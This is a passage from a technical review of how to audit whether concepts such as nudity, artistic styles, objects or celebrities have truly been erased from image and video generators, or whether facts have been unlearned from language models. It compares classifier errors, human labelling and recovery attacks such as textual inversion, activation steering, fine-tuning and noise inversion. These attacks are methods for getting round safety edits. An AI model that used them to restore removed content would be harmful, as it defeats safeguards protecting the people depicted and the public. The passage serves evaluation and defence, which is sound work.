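Different cut-offs alone can explain a very low kappa. If CLIP flags 29% of a generator's pictures and NudeNet flags 0.8%, kappa can't exceed 0.04, even if CLIP flags every picture that NudeNet does. But different cut-offs can't explain a very low kappa between detectors that flag similar shares, such as NudeNet and the whole-image detector on the UCE pictures. If the limit of 0.21 on kappa covers that pair too, at most 6.5% of the pictures were flagged by both, and each detector failed to flag most of the pictures that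 the other flagged. At least one of them must then have been wrong about a large part of UCE's pictures, despite their similar totals.

The paper certifies a leak of at least 0.9% for RECE, but this lower limit applies only to how often the detector flags an image. To estimate how many images actually contain nudity, the paper applies the correction formula (under the name Rogan–Gladen) with plausible guesses for the detector's error rates: a hit rate between 0.90 and 0.98 and a false-alarm rate between 1% and 5%. UCE's 16.4% becomes a true share between 12.3% and 17.3%, so a real leak remains across the assumed range. RECE's 1.4% becomes a share between 0 and 0.45%, so its flagged images may contain no nudity.

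According to the paper, the correction can't change the ranking, because a higher q always gives a higher p. That holds as long as h and f are the same for every generator. Suppose f is 0.005 for every method, but one method distorts bodies so much that the detector's hit rate h falls from 0.80 to 0.40. A flagged share of 3% for that method corresponds to a true share of 6.3%, while a flagged share of 4% for an undistorted method corresponds to 4.4%, so the method with fewer flagged images actually produces the target more often.

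Even without such a distortion, the order of two methods can reverse between classifiers when the gap is small. On the I2P prompts, RECE is slightly ahead of ESD under NudeNet but slightly behind it under the whole-image detector. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the data doesn't show which method ranks higher.

### How the prompts change the answer

The classifier flags 14.1% of SLD's images on the I2P prompts and 85.5% on the explicit ones. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* attributes this difference to SLD's guidance, which was developed on prompts like those in I2P and does not change the model's weights. Someone who tested only on I2P could easily believe that SLD had removed most of the nudity.

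But much of the difference comes from the prompts. The unedited generator's nudity rate rises from 19.7% on I2P to 88.2% on the explicit prompts, because explicit prompts ask for nudity and most I2P prompts don't. SLD leaves 72% of the unedited generator's nudity on I2P and 97% on the explicit prompts. It does little in either case, and comparing it with the unedited generator on I2P alone would have shown this.

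The paper calls the methods that edit weights stable across the two sets of prompts. ESD is stable relative to the baseline, leaving 10% of the nudity on I2P and 11% on the explicit prompts. UCE is less so, leaving 50% on I2P and 19% on the explicit prompts. UCE's edit redirected the phrase "a nude person", which appears word for word in one of the four explicit prompts, so it may have done better there because the test resembled the edit.

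An erasure score therefore depends on both the generator and the prompts. If the prompts c come from some distribution, the true share of images that contain the target is the average of P(target | c) over that distribution. This average can be low because the generator rarely draws the target for any prompt, or because it almost always draws it for a few rare prompts. The difference matters if users are expected to search for prompts that produce the target.

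### The barrier measure

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* also tries to avoid relying on prompts, by measuring how hard an edited generator must be pushed to draw the target. The audit adds a small push at each step of the generation and adjusts the pushes until the finished picture contains the target. The barrier is the total size of these pushes, which the audit keeps as small as possible. In theory, the smallest possible barrier equals −ln p, where p is the generator's own probability of producing the target, so a high barrier means that the generator rarely produces it. The search requires both CLIP and a second detector to recognise the target, and neither is used to calculate the flagged shares.

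For nudity, the barrier was 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE, and the methods with higher barriers had lower flagged shares. Across 18 combinations of target and method, the rank correlation between barrier and flagged share was −0.76 (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). When two methods were compared on the same target, the one with the higher barrier had the lower flagged share in all 18 comparisons. Eleven of these involved SLD, whose barrier is close to zero, so only seven compared the other methods with each other.

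The absolute values of the barriers mean little. A flagged share of 1.4% corresponds to a −ln p of 4.3, not 224.5. The search finds a way to the target but not necessarily the easiest one, and a longer search cut several barriers by 40% or more. Values for different targets also aren't comparable. UCE has a barrier of 286 for gas pumps and still draws them in 26% of pictures, while RECE has a barrier of about 279 for churches and draws them in 7%. A low barrier is good evidence that the target is easy to reach, since the search has found it, but a high one may only mean that the search did badly. Measuring how far an edit had moved the weights predicted the order almost as well, in 18 of 19 comparisons, though this requires a copy of the original weights and can't be used for SLD.

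### Errors that make an erasure look better than it is

Most tests prompt for the target by name. *EMMA* shows how much such tests can miss. It covers 206 targets, from bicycles to brand logos. It prompts for each one by name, by synonym where one exists, and by descriptions that avoid the name. For "dog", one description begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". The flagged shares below are averages over 79 kinds of object. The MACE method redirects the unwanted concept to an unrelated one, here "sky".

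| Prompt | Unedited | MACE | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 17.4% |
| Synonym | 59.1% | 9.5% | 17.9% | 19.9% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 22.0% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 29.5% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

When prompts name the object, MACE looks nearly perfect and UCE looks worst, but UCE does better than MACE when prompts describe the object at length. MACE had mostly cut the link between the object's name and its picture, and the generator could still produce the picture from a description.

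Even before editing, the generator follows descriptions less reliably than names, so the edited scores should be compared with those in the unedited column. Relative to those, MACE leaves 1.5% of the objects when the prompt uses the name and 38% when it uses a long description, a wider gap than in the raw scores.

The unedited generator produces a recognisable picture of the right celebrity from only 4.0% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones. An erasure rate of 98% on such prompts therefore does not show that the erasure worked, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

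For objects at least, the descriptions are clear enough to count as requests for the target. Wei and colleagues gave 94 of the descriptions to four native English speakers, who had to pick the right concept from five options, two of which looked similar to it. They chose correctly for every object description and for 80% of the art-style descriptions.

A classifier can also understate what remains by missing a target that the generator has drawn badly. The supplement to *EMMA* offers some evidence that classifiers do worse on images from edited generators. Wei and colleagues labelled the objects in pictures by hand and compared their labels with those of three classifiers, measuring overlap as the number of labels in both lists divided by the number in either.

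| Classifier | Unedited generator | Average of three edited generators |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, trained to list objects | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes captions | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.51 |

The drop is large, but the overlap isn't a hit rate for the target, because it counts every object in the picture. In the supplement's example, the edit was supposed to remove backpacks, and the picture contained a person, a handbag and a backpack. The caption model found the backpack, missed the other two objects and added a mobile phone, which gives an overlap of 0.25. CLIP missed the backpack but scored higher, at 0.4, because it found the person and the handbag, even though it also added a suitcase and a book that weren't there.

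Another difference is that Wei and colleagues prompted the unedited generator by name only, but the edited ones by both name and description, so some of the drop may come from busier scenes. Still, given these figures, it is risky to apply a hit rate measured on an unedited generator to an edited one, as the simple form of the correction does.

In the extreme case, the classifier fails to find the target because the edit has damaged the generator's images in general. Li and colleagues report an erasure rate of 100% on all six main targets for SAeUron, a method that intervenes in the generator's internal activity. But the generator's average CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 25.75 to 14.07 on ordinary captions. After SAeUron erased Van Gogh's style, the generator also produced no recognisable apples, cups, sofas, bicycles or dogs in the test.

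Damage of that size is easy to spot on ordinary prompts, but damage that occurs only when the prompt names the target is harder to spot because the usual quality checks are designed to use other prompts. To rule it out, an auditor should check whether target prompts produce good pictures of something else. If the prompt is "a church in a field", a picture of a plain field is more informative than a grey smear, although the generator may be able to draw churches in either case.

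### Errors that make an erasure look worse than it is

Classifiers can also detect a target in a picture that contains only part of it. Bare feet count as nudity under the nine-part rule, and a patch of white dimples might put "golf ball" among a classifier's top five predictions. An edit that removed the concept as a whole but left such fragments would score poorly.

Chen and colleagues measure how this affects nudity by subtracting the reduction in exposed feet, armpits and bellies from the reduction in exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks. The mildest SLD setting they tested scored +12 percentage points, so it acted mainly on what people would call nudity. SalUn, which retrains the weights most involved in the concept, scored −6 points. It had removed feet and bellies more thoroughly than genitals. When all nine parts are counted together, SalUn scores better for removing feet, and the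 SLD setting scores worse for leaving them in.

The top-ten rule for styles probably produces false alarms as well. SAeUron's pictures are a useful test because they match their prompts poorly. When Li and colleagues prompted that generator for five painters other than Van Gogh, the average CLIPScore was 14.02, compared with 31.54 for the unedited generator. The classifier still ranked the right painter in its top ten for 45% of the pictures. Some traces of the styles may have survived, but a classifier that finds Monet or Munch in nearly half of such pictures would probably find traces of an erased painter too.

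Searching for pictures that a classifier accepts makes false alarms even more likely. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* uses two detectors in its barrier search because an optimiser can produce a picture that CLIP accepts as showing the target but an independent detector rejects. The same risk applies to any audit that generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Finally, the replacement can look like the target. In Wei and colleagues' tests, UCE redirected each object to a more general category, such as "cat" to "animal". Since cats are animals, the generator will sometimes draw a cat even when the redirection works perfectly. This may account for part of UCE's 17.4% on named objects, whereas MACE avoids the problem by redirecting to "sky". A generator that had never seen a cat wouldn't draw one for either "cat" or "animal", so UCE's cats do show that the generator can still draw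 them. But they are a poor measure of how well the edit redirected the prompt.

### Human judges

People seem the obvious check on these errors, and they judge odd but recognisable pictures better than a classifier does, but they also have their own cut-offs. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between people and classifiers to different levels of tolerance, and part to abstract or artistic content and picture quality. A majority vote among three experts reduces the influence of any one person's cut-off, but it doesn't help if all three share the same one.

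An audit needs a classifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate for an erased target in pictures from a generator that is supposed to have lost it. The existing human labels don't yet provide these rates. Chen and colleagues' experts saw only pictures from the unedited generator. Wei and colleagues labelled 600 pictures from edited generators, 50 for each combination of three methods and four objects, but they published only the overlap between lists of objects.

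An auditor could get around the missing rates with a fairly small amount of labelling. Let a be the share of flagged pictures in which people see the target, and m the share of unflagged pictures in which they see it. Then

p = q·a + (1 − q)·m

which requires neither h nor f. Suppose a classifier flags 45 of 1,500 pictures, or 3%. People look at all 45 and confirm 20. They also look at 200 unflagged pictures chosen at random and find the target in four. The estimate is 0.03 × 0.44 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 3.3%, and more than half of it comes from pictures that the classifier had passed. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

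The four missed pictures also account for most of the uncertainty. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so p is between roughly 2% and 6%. Checking only the flagged pictures would have corrected the false alarms but not the misses, which were the larger error.

The judges shouldn't know which pictures the classifier flagged or which generator produced each picture, since someone who expects to find a trace of Van Gogh is likely to see one. Researchers could measure the judges' own hit and false-alarm rates by mixing in pictures from the unedited generator and pictures known to lack the target.

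### Where a classifier is enough

A high share of flagged images needs little correction for false alarms. After UCE was used to erase churches, the classifier in *Beyond Prompt Attacks* still listed "church" among its five best guesses for 85.9% of the pictures. No believable false-alarm rate could account for that, so the generator can evidently still draw churches. For RECE the share was 7.0%, and the gap between the two methods is far larger than a moderate difference in error rates would explain. The test takes a few minutes of computing time per generator and is enough for a developer who wants to discard the methods that plainly don't work.

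When the flagged share is low, the classifier is still useful for finding pictures to check by hand. RECE's 1.4% for nudity amounts to 21 pictures. A person can look through them in a few minutes and see whether they are nudes or false alarms, which a confidence interval around the 1.4% cannot show.

A developer who uses a classifier to improve an edit needs a different one to test it. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* took pictures of nudity that NudeNet had flagged after the UCE edit and used them to calculate a further edit. NudeNet then flagged none of 1,500 new pictures, down from 16.2%. The share flagged by the whole-image detector, which had played no part in making the edit, also fell, from 21.8% to 0.13%. This second drop means that the nudity had almost certainly disappeared from the pictures, at least for the explicit prompts in the test, rather than changed into forms that NudeNet misses.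 The test doesn't show whether the generator could still produce nudity for someone who tried harder, and even zero flags in 1,500 pictures only puts an upper limit on how often it appears under those prompts.

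## Recovery attacks and what a successful recovery proves

A generator that never draws the target in an ordinary test may still draw it for someone who tries harder. A recovery attack is a deliberate attempt to make it do so. An auditor can use the attack to test whether the target is still there, but like any other detector, it can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a target that is still there, or produce one that was gone.

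The second error is possible even when a model draws a church after an attack, because every attack puts something into the model. If what the attack adds already contains enough of the target, success shows only that the model could use what it received. The form of this risk depends on what the attack changes.

| What the attack changes | What a success measures | How the attack might supply the target |
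|---|---|---|
| The input: words, or vectors of numbers in place of words | whether any input still leads to the target | the vector may describe the target |
| The starting noise, or part of a picture | whether the model can build the target without help from the prompt | the noise or the partial picture may contain it |
| Internal activity | whether later layers still respond to a signal for the target | the added signal may carry it |
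| The weights | how much training brings the target back | the training may teach it anew |

### Different attacks recover different targets

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the edit steers the generator away from the target when prompted for it, but the knowledge stays in place. In destruction, the edit makes the target improbable, whatever the guidance. The prompt still pulls the generator towards the target, so it produces something similar instead.

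Avoidance hides a target. Destruction is closer to removal but not identical to it, since the model may still be able to draw a very improbable picture.

To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues attacked seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three painting styles as targets. Textual inversion fits a vector to example pictures and uses it in place of a word. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial prompt. In the completion test, the unedited generator does the first fifth of the work on a picture and the edited one finishes it. The noise test adds extra randomness at every step. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the target. The last column instead gives the share of correct pictures for unrelated prompts.

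| Edit | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion | Noise | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
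| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

(ESD-x changes only the layers through which the prompt steers the picture, and ESD-u changes the others. Task Vector trains a copy to draw the target more often and then moves the weights the opposite way. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them.)

Each of the four attacks is the most successful against at least one edit. An auditor who used only UnlearnDiffAtk would rate RECE about as highly as gradient ascent, although textual inversion brings the target back in 58.2% of RECE's pictures. With textual inversion alone, the auditor would rate STEREO level with Task Vector, but completion shows a clear difference between them. The attacks also differ on single targets. In one case, both input attacks failed to bring back a church, but extra noise succeeded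 with the same prompt and seed.

The paper classes UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as closest to destruction. As separate evidence, it tracks what a generator draws in place of the target as the edit gets stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one replacement, while both versions of ESD produced a variety of pictures. But the edits that best resist attack also do the most damage. Only about 52% of unrelated pictures were correct after gradient ascent, compared with 75% after UCE, so gradient ascent may resist attack partly because it makes the generator draw everything less well.

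The completion scores are hard to interpret without a control, because the unedited generator has already put something of the target into the partial picture. STEREO's score rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unedited generator does a fifth of the steps instead of a tenth. Scores from a related test, which hides part of a picture and has the model fill it in, are even harder to interpret, because the classifier judges the whole picture, including the part of the target that was never hidden. All seven edits scored between 62% and 69% on that test. Giving the same partial pictures to a generator that never learned the target would show how much of these scores comes from the pictures themselves.

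### How much an attack misses

Some edits certainly leave the target in the model, so they can be used to estimate an attack's hit rate. Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, attacked video generators with a method resembling textual inversion. They fitted a vector to reference videos from the unedited model, and added a second objective that pulls the result towards the content and movement of those videos. Two of the three edits they tested, NegPrompt and SAFREE, don't change the weights and only suppress the target during generation. The third, T2VUnlearning, fine-tunes the model. The table shows how often CogVideoX-2B, one of their three generators, produced the target before and after the attack.

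| Target | Unedited | NegPrompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 56.1% | 42.8% → 56.2% | 35.2% → 56.2% | 19.6% → 28.9% |
| Ten objects, average | 56.2% | 25.0% → 35.0% | 14.5% → 19.5% | 7.4% → 10.3% |

For nudity, the attack completely undid NegPrompt and SAFREE, the two edits that leave the weights unchanged, but closed only a quarter of the gap that T2VUnlearning had opened. This is fair evidence that T2VUnlearning made a deeper change. For objects, the attack closed only about 32% of the gap under NegPrompt and 12% under SAFREE, although neither had removed anything. The 6% under T2VUnlearning is therefore weak evidence of how much of the model's ability to generate the objects remains.

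An attack can give a model new information through its input even when the model's weights are frozen. Textual inversion was designed to make a generator draw new things, such as a particular person's dog, by encoding a description of them in the vector. Soft token attacks can do the same to language models. Xie and colleagues' argument that any recovery must come from information already in the model, because its weights stay frozen, is therefore too strong.

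In a video, a target can be absent from the first frames and appear later, or appear only briefly in the middle. In CogVideoX-2B, nudity scores drifted upwards over the course of a video under NegPrompt and SAFREE, even without an attack. Averaging over all frames can hide this, as can checking only the opening frames.

### Adding the target's signal inside the model

A recovery attack can also change the model's internal activity directly instead of changing the prompt. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the unedited generator's activity on pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog. From the features that responded to the target, they picked a few dozen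 that responded more weakly after the edit. They then added the original responses on those features to the edited generator's activity while it drew new scenes.

As a control, they assigned the same numbers to other features chosen at random. If any push of that size could produce a cat, the random version would produce cats too. The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 targets, and these are some of the results for UCE, as the share of pictures in which a detector found the target:

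| Target | Unedited | UCE with target features | UCE with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Bicycle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nudity | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Seurat's style | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Pikachu | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Monet's style | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of the 78 combinations of target and method, 67 were suitable for the test. Shi and colleagues count 40 as recovered, meaning that the target features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. These 40 include 26 of the 28 tested combinations that targeted objects or nudity. Monet stayed at zero under all six methods.

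The 0.76 for cats is probably too optimistic. The audit ran twice for each combination, once with each of two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene, and the published table shows the better result. The researchers had also seen the test scenes before settling some of their choices, and they call the table exploratory. When they fixed the method first and generated new pictures of cats, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the target features and 0 of 48 with random features. If the choice of features made no difference, all seven would fall in the target group only about once in 160 times, so the effect is real, but the success rate of 15% is far below 76%. Three people who judged a sample of cat pictures found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the target features and 1 of 20 with the random ones.

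The random control doesn't settle whether the added features supplied the cat. It shows that the content of the added signal matters, but that would also be true if the signal carried all the information about the cat. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the signal can bring out the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it. But the signal for Pikachu produced no Pikachu in the UCE-edited model, so such a signal isn't always enough. The result for cats shows that the edited generator can still turn a cat signal into an image of a cat, but not whether it could produce that signal by itself.

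Monet's brushwork came back when the researchers added the whole average difference in activity, without selecting features, so the zero for Monet does not show that the style is gone either. The sparse version worked poorly for most painting styles.

### Bringing the target back by training

Changing the weights is the most powerful kind of attack and the one most likely to teach the model something new. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, briefly fine-tuned generators from which ESD or UCE had erased ten kinds of object. One of their two attacks runs ESD's own training signal in reverse. The other, DreamBooth, trains the generator on a few pictures of the target. Average accuracy, as judged by a classifier, changed as follows:

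| Edit | Unedited | After the edit | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Each attack took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card, which matters for the definition of "gone" that depends on the resources recovery takes. A developer who publishes weights edited with ESD can't expect the edit to stop others from recovering these objects.

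The scores give some hint of whether the training restored the objects or taught them again. After reversed ESD, the ESD-edited generator scored 100% on French horns and 9.75% on cassette players, compared with 99.75% and 6.75% for the unedited generator. Bringing back the original's weaknesses along with its strengths looks like restoration, but the result would look the same if the training copied the unedited generator's predictions. Liu and Zhang describe the training signal as coming from the edited model, but their formula doesn't make clear which model's predictions it uses.

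DreamBooth, by contrast, can add to what the generator knew before the edit. On styles, measured similarity to Rembrandt was 0.19 for the unedited generator, 0.04 after ESD and 0.87 after DreamBooth. Restoring lost knowledge can't explain a score more than four times the original, so the example pictures must have added something. DreamBooth can also make a generator worse. The UCE-edited generator still drew recognisable golf balls 68.5% of the time, but only 15% of the time after DreamBooth training on golf balls. The attack caused this drop, so an auditor can't use it to judge the edit.

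### Rebuilding a picture from noise

Many samplers for diffusion models are deterministic, so a given starting noise always leads to the same picture. Inversion runs the process backwards, from a picture to a starting noise that should lead to it. An auditor can invert a photograph of a church with the edited generator, run the generator forwards from that noise and check whether it reproduces the church.

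Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, did this for nine erasure methods and six targets, and every edited generator could rebuild the pictures in good quality. They also asked whether the starting noises were believable, since an absurd starting point could lead to almost anything. Generation normally starts from random normal noise z with D components, for which the negative log-likelihood is

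NLL(z) = ½ (‖z‖² + D ln 2π)

Inversion doesn't work equally well on every image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, D is 16,384, so natural noise has an NLL of about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90. Inverting one picture of a church gave a noise with an NLL of 23,050, which is fairly ordinary. When the researchers cut the same picture into small patches and shuffled them, the NLL was 23,890, about seven standard deviations too high, and the rebuilt picture was poor.

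They inverted ordinary photographs that don't show the target as a baseline. They measured how far the target pictures' NLLs were from those of natural noise, then divided that distance by the same distance for the ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the edited generator can reach the target as naturally as it reaches other images, and a thorough erasure should give a much higher ratio. The highest they found was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many edits gave ratios close to the unedited generator's.

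This comparison detects edits that make the target harder to reach than other things. It can't show how inversion behaves on something the generator has never learned, because the generator has learned what is in the ordinary photographs. The formula also depends only on the length of z, so a noise vector of the right length could pass the test and still contain a faint outline of the church.

The same researchers found at least ten very different starting noises for each of several target pictures, and they take this as a sign that full erasure may be intractable. It might equally mean that inversion can steer many starting points towards whatever picture the auditor supplies.

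Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, tested that suspicion by using an untrained network to invert 50 pictures for each of two targets. The network's weights were random, so it contained no information about any target, and every recovery was a false alarm.

| Inversion method | False alarms, Van Gogh's style | False alarms, Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% | 86% |
| More accurate (TINA) | 60% | 88% |
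| TINA, starting from a partly noised picture | 28% | 60% |
| The same, with unnatural paths penalised (TINA+) | 0% | 0% |

An idealised case shows how a network that knows nothing can return a face. Write z₀ for the encoded picture and a_t for the share of its variance that should remain after t noising steps, which falls from 1 to nearly 0. On a natural path,

z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · noise

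If the network always predicts zero noise, each backward step only makes the picture fainter. The supposed starting noise is then √a_T · z₀, a very faint copy of the picture. The forward steps reverse this scaling and return the picture intact, although the network has contributed nothing.

Such a path betrays itself by its size. The squared length of z_t should be about

a_t ‖z₀‖² + (1 − a_t) D

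but the shrinking copy lacks the second term. TINA+ computes how many standard deviations the squared length falls short of this value and penalises large shortfalls while it searches for the path. On the untrained network, the penalty prevented every false recovery, though with 50 pictures per target the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

With the penalty in place, Xiang and colleagues attacked twelve erasure methods without using text. For nudity, the attack succeeded in 92% of cases on average, compared with 57% for the best text-based attack. The contrast was greatest for edits trained to withstand text attacks. On a version of Stable Diffusion from which STEREO had erased three celebrities, five text-based attacks never succeeded, while TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%.

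These recoveries are better evidence than those from plain inversion, but an untrained network is a very easy negative control. A generator trained on everything except churches would still have learned to produce walls, windows and sky, and might well rebuild a church along a natural path. The scores for churches give some reason for this worry. They lie between 90% and 94% for seven of the eight edits, while the best text attack ranged from 4% to 98% on those seven. All seven edits may have left the knowledge of churches equally intact, or the test may mostly measure a general ability to rebuild pictures. Running TINA+ on a generator never trained on churches would distinguish between these explanations.

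### Repeated tries

An attack that fails can usually run again, and auditors tend to report the best result. Suppose a single try has a false-alarm rate f. If the auditor makes k independent tries and counts any success as a recovery, the false-alarm rate becomes

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. The figure is lower if the tries tend to agree, and it stays at 1% if they always agree.

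Repeated tries are legitimate because they also raise the hit rate. If a hidden target shows up in 2% of tries and an absent one in 1%, a single try hardly distinguishes them. Over 100 independent tries, the chances of at least one appearance are 87% and 63%, and d' rises from 0.27 to 0.77. However, it is a mistake to judge the best of 100 tries by the false-alarm rate of one try. An auditor can avoid this by treating the whole search as a single trial and running the same search, with the same number of tries, on models that never learned the target.

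The noise test by Lu and colleagues, for example, runs several times and keeps the picture that best matches the target's name. After erasure with ESD-u, it found the target in 27.7% of cases, compared with 13.0% for an ordinary random sampler. But seven independent tries with the ordinary sampler would produce the target at least once in 62% of cases. Showing that the extra noise helps would require giving both samplers the same number of tries.

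Repetition can be less obvious. A classifier that checks every frame of a 49-frame video has 49 chances to err. If it wrongly flagged 1% of frames and the errors were independent, 39% of target-free videos would contain at least one flagged frame. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike. An attack that optimises its input makes a new attempt at every step, but nobody can say how many independent attempts that amounts to, so the false-alarm rate can only be found by measuring it.

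### Training on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) keep the attack from teaching a language model the facts it is tested on. They divide the facts that the model was supposed to forget into two groups, retrain it on the first group, and test it only on the second. The facts are independent, so nobody could work out the second group from the first. If the model still regains the second group, it must have had those facts all along, and the retraining only undid a general tendency to withhold them.

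The method rests on an exact definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the answer is gone from the weights, they would look no different, apart from randomness in training, had the true answer been the other one. In symbols, where Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Accuracy on the second group is a practical estimate of it.

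Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of historical events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They define the recovery rate as the edited model's accuracy on the second group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training. Allowing for guesses lowers that figure somewhat, but most of the facts were still in the model. If the original scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or 79% of the distance between guessing and the original.

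The paper also includes the two controls that most recovery studies lack. As a negative control, the researchers used invented birthdays that the model had never learned. Retraining on one group of these birthdays raised accuracy on the other group to at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. This small excess may come from testing six learning rates at six stages of training and reporting the best score. With 157 questions, the best of 36 independent guessing scores would be about 32%.

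For the positive control, they taught a model other birthdays using only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half, so the facts had to survive. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining on one group of birthdays raised accuracy on the other to 83%. So, at least in these cases, retraining recovers hidden facts but leaves accuracy near chance when the facts are absent.

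The test can also give a negative result after unlearning. When the model had learned birthdays through a short fine-tuning, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is roughly what a model that had never learned the birthdays would achieve. This supports the concern that the invented facts in benchmarks such as TOFU may be easier to remove than facts from the original training.

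The design depends on having many facts that reveal nothing about each other. A skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces, and neither does a painter's style. If an auditor retrained a model on half of Van Gogh's paintings, the model would also learn a good deal about the rest.

### Relearning speed

For a skill, the auditor can measure how fast it comes back by counting the fine-tuning examples, n_edited, that the edited model needs to reach a given level of performance. Deeb and Roger point out that this number can't be interpreted without a baseline.

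If a never-learned model needs n_never examples to reach the same level, the saving is

1 − n_edited / n_never

If the edited model needs 200 examples to reach a given level of performance and a model that never learned the skill needs 2,000, the saving is 90%, and most of the skill was probably still there. Removal would produce a saving near zero. The unedited model can't serve as the comparison because it already performs at that level and needs no examples.

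For a capability from a language model's original training, the baseline could come from work such as *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filters pretraining data to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Filtered models can serve as negative controls in an audit if they match the edited model in size and general ability. A weaker model would learn everything more slowly and exaggerate the saving. The filter must also have worked, because a control that picked up part of the skill from other text would learn it quickly and make a skill hidden in the edited model look absent.

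Slow relearning can mislead too, because some methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune, whether or not it has lost the capability. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, and with a wider search over training settings they recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An auditor should therefore search equally thoroughly for each model and compare the fastest relearning found. Teaching both models an unrelated new skill would also help, because a model that is also slow to learn that skill is hard to train in general.

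### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack proves that one attacker, with a particular kind of access and budget, did not recover the target. This may be enough for a developer who worries about exactly that attacker. How strongly the failure suggests that the target is gone depends on how often the same attack succeeds when the target is hidden. The object results in *PROBE* show that such success can be rare.

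Sometimes an attack clearly fails as a search, whatever the model still holds. Xie and colleagues tried to recover Donald Trump's face from an edited version of the larger CogVideoX-5B. The similarity to Trump fell from 0.12 before the attack to −0.01 after it, so the attack ended up further from its target than it started. They infer that too little of the identity remained for the attack to find, but a failed search doesn't establish that.

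Several failed attacks are stronger evidence of removal than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three attacks finds half of all hidden targets. Together they will miss one hidden target in eight if they work independently, but one in two, the same as one attack alone, if they always succeed and fail together. The five text-based attacks on STEREO's celebrities all go through the prompt, which is the route STEREO was trained to block, so their five scores of zero are only slightly stronger evidence than one. An auditor would learn more by choosing one attack from each row of the table at the start of this section.

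Even then, a model might still contain the target in a form that no attack in the set can recover. Deeb and Roger give the example of an unlearning method that hides every fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on some facts would then not recover the others, even though they were still there. All of these attacks also test whether the model can produce the target, so they can miss a model that still recognises it but no longer draws or states it.

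## Readings taken from inside the model

An auditor who has the weights can look for the target without getting the model to produce it. Each input produces a long list of numbers in every layer of the network, and these numbers may contain information about the target that never reaches the output. To find it, auditors mostly use probes, which are small predictors trained to infer the target from these numbers.

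### How a probe works and how it goes wrong

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an edited network can still tell Van Goghs from other paintings. The auditor shows it a few hundred pictures of each kind and records the activity h at one layer. The simplest probe computes

P(Van Gogh) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

and training adjusts w and b until the result is close to 1 for Van Goghs and close to 0 for the rest. The network itself stays as it was. The probe's AUC on new pictures then shows how well the activity separates the two groups. This kind of probe is linear, because it only weights the numbers in h and adds them up.

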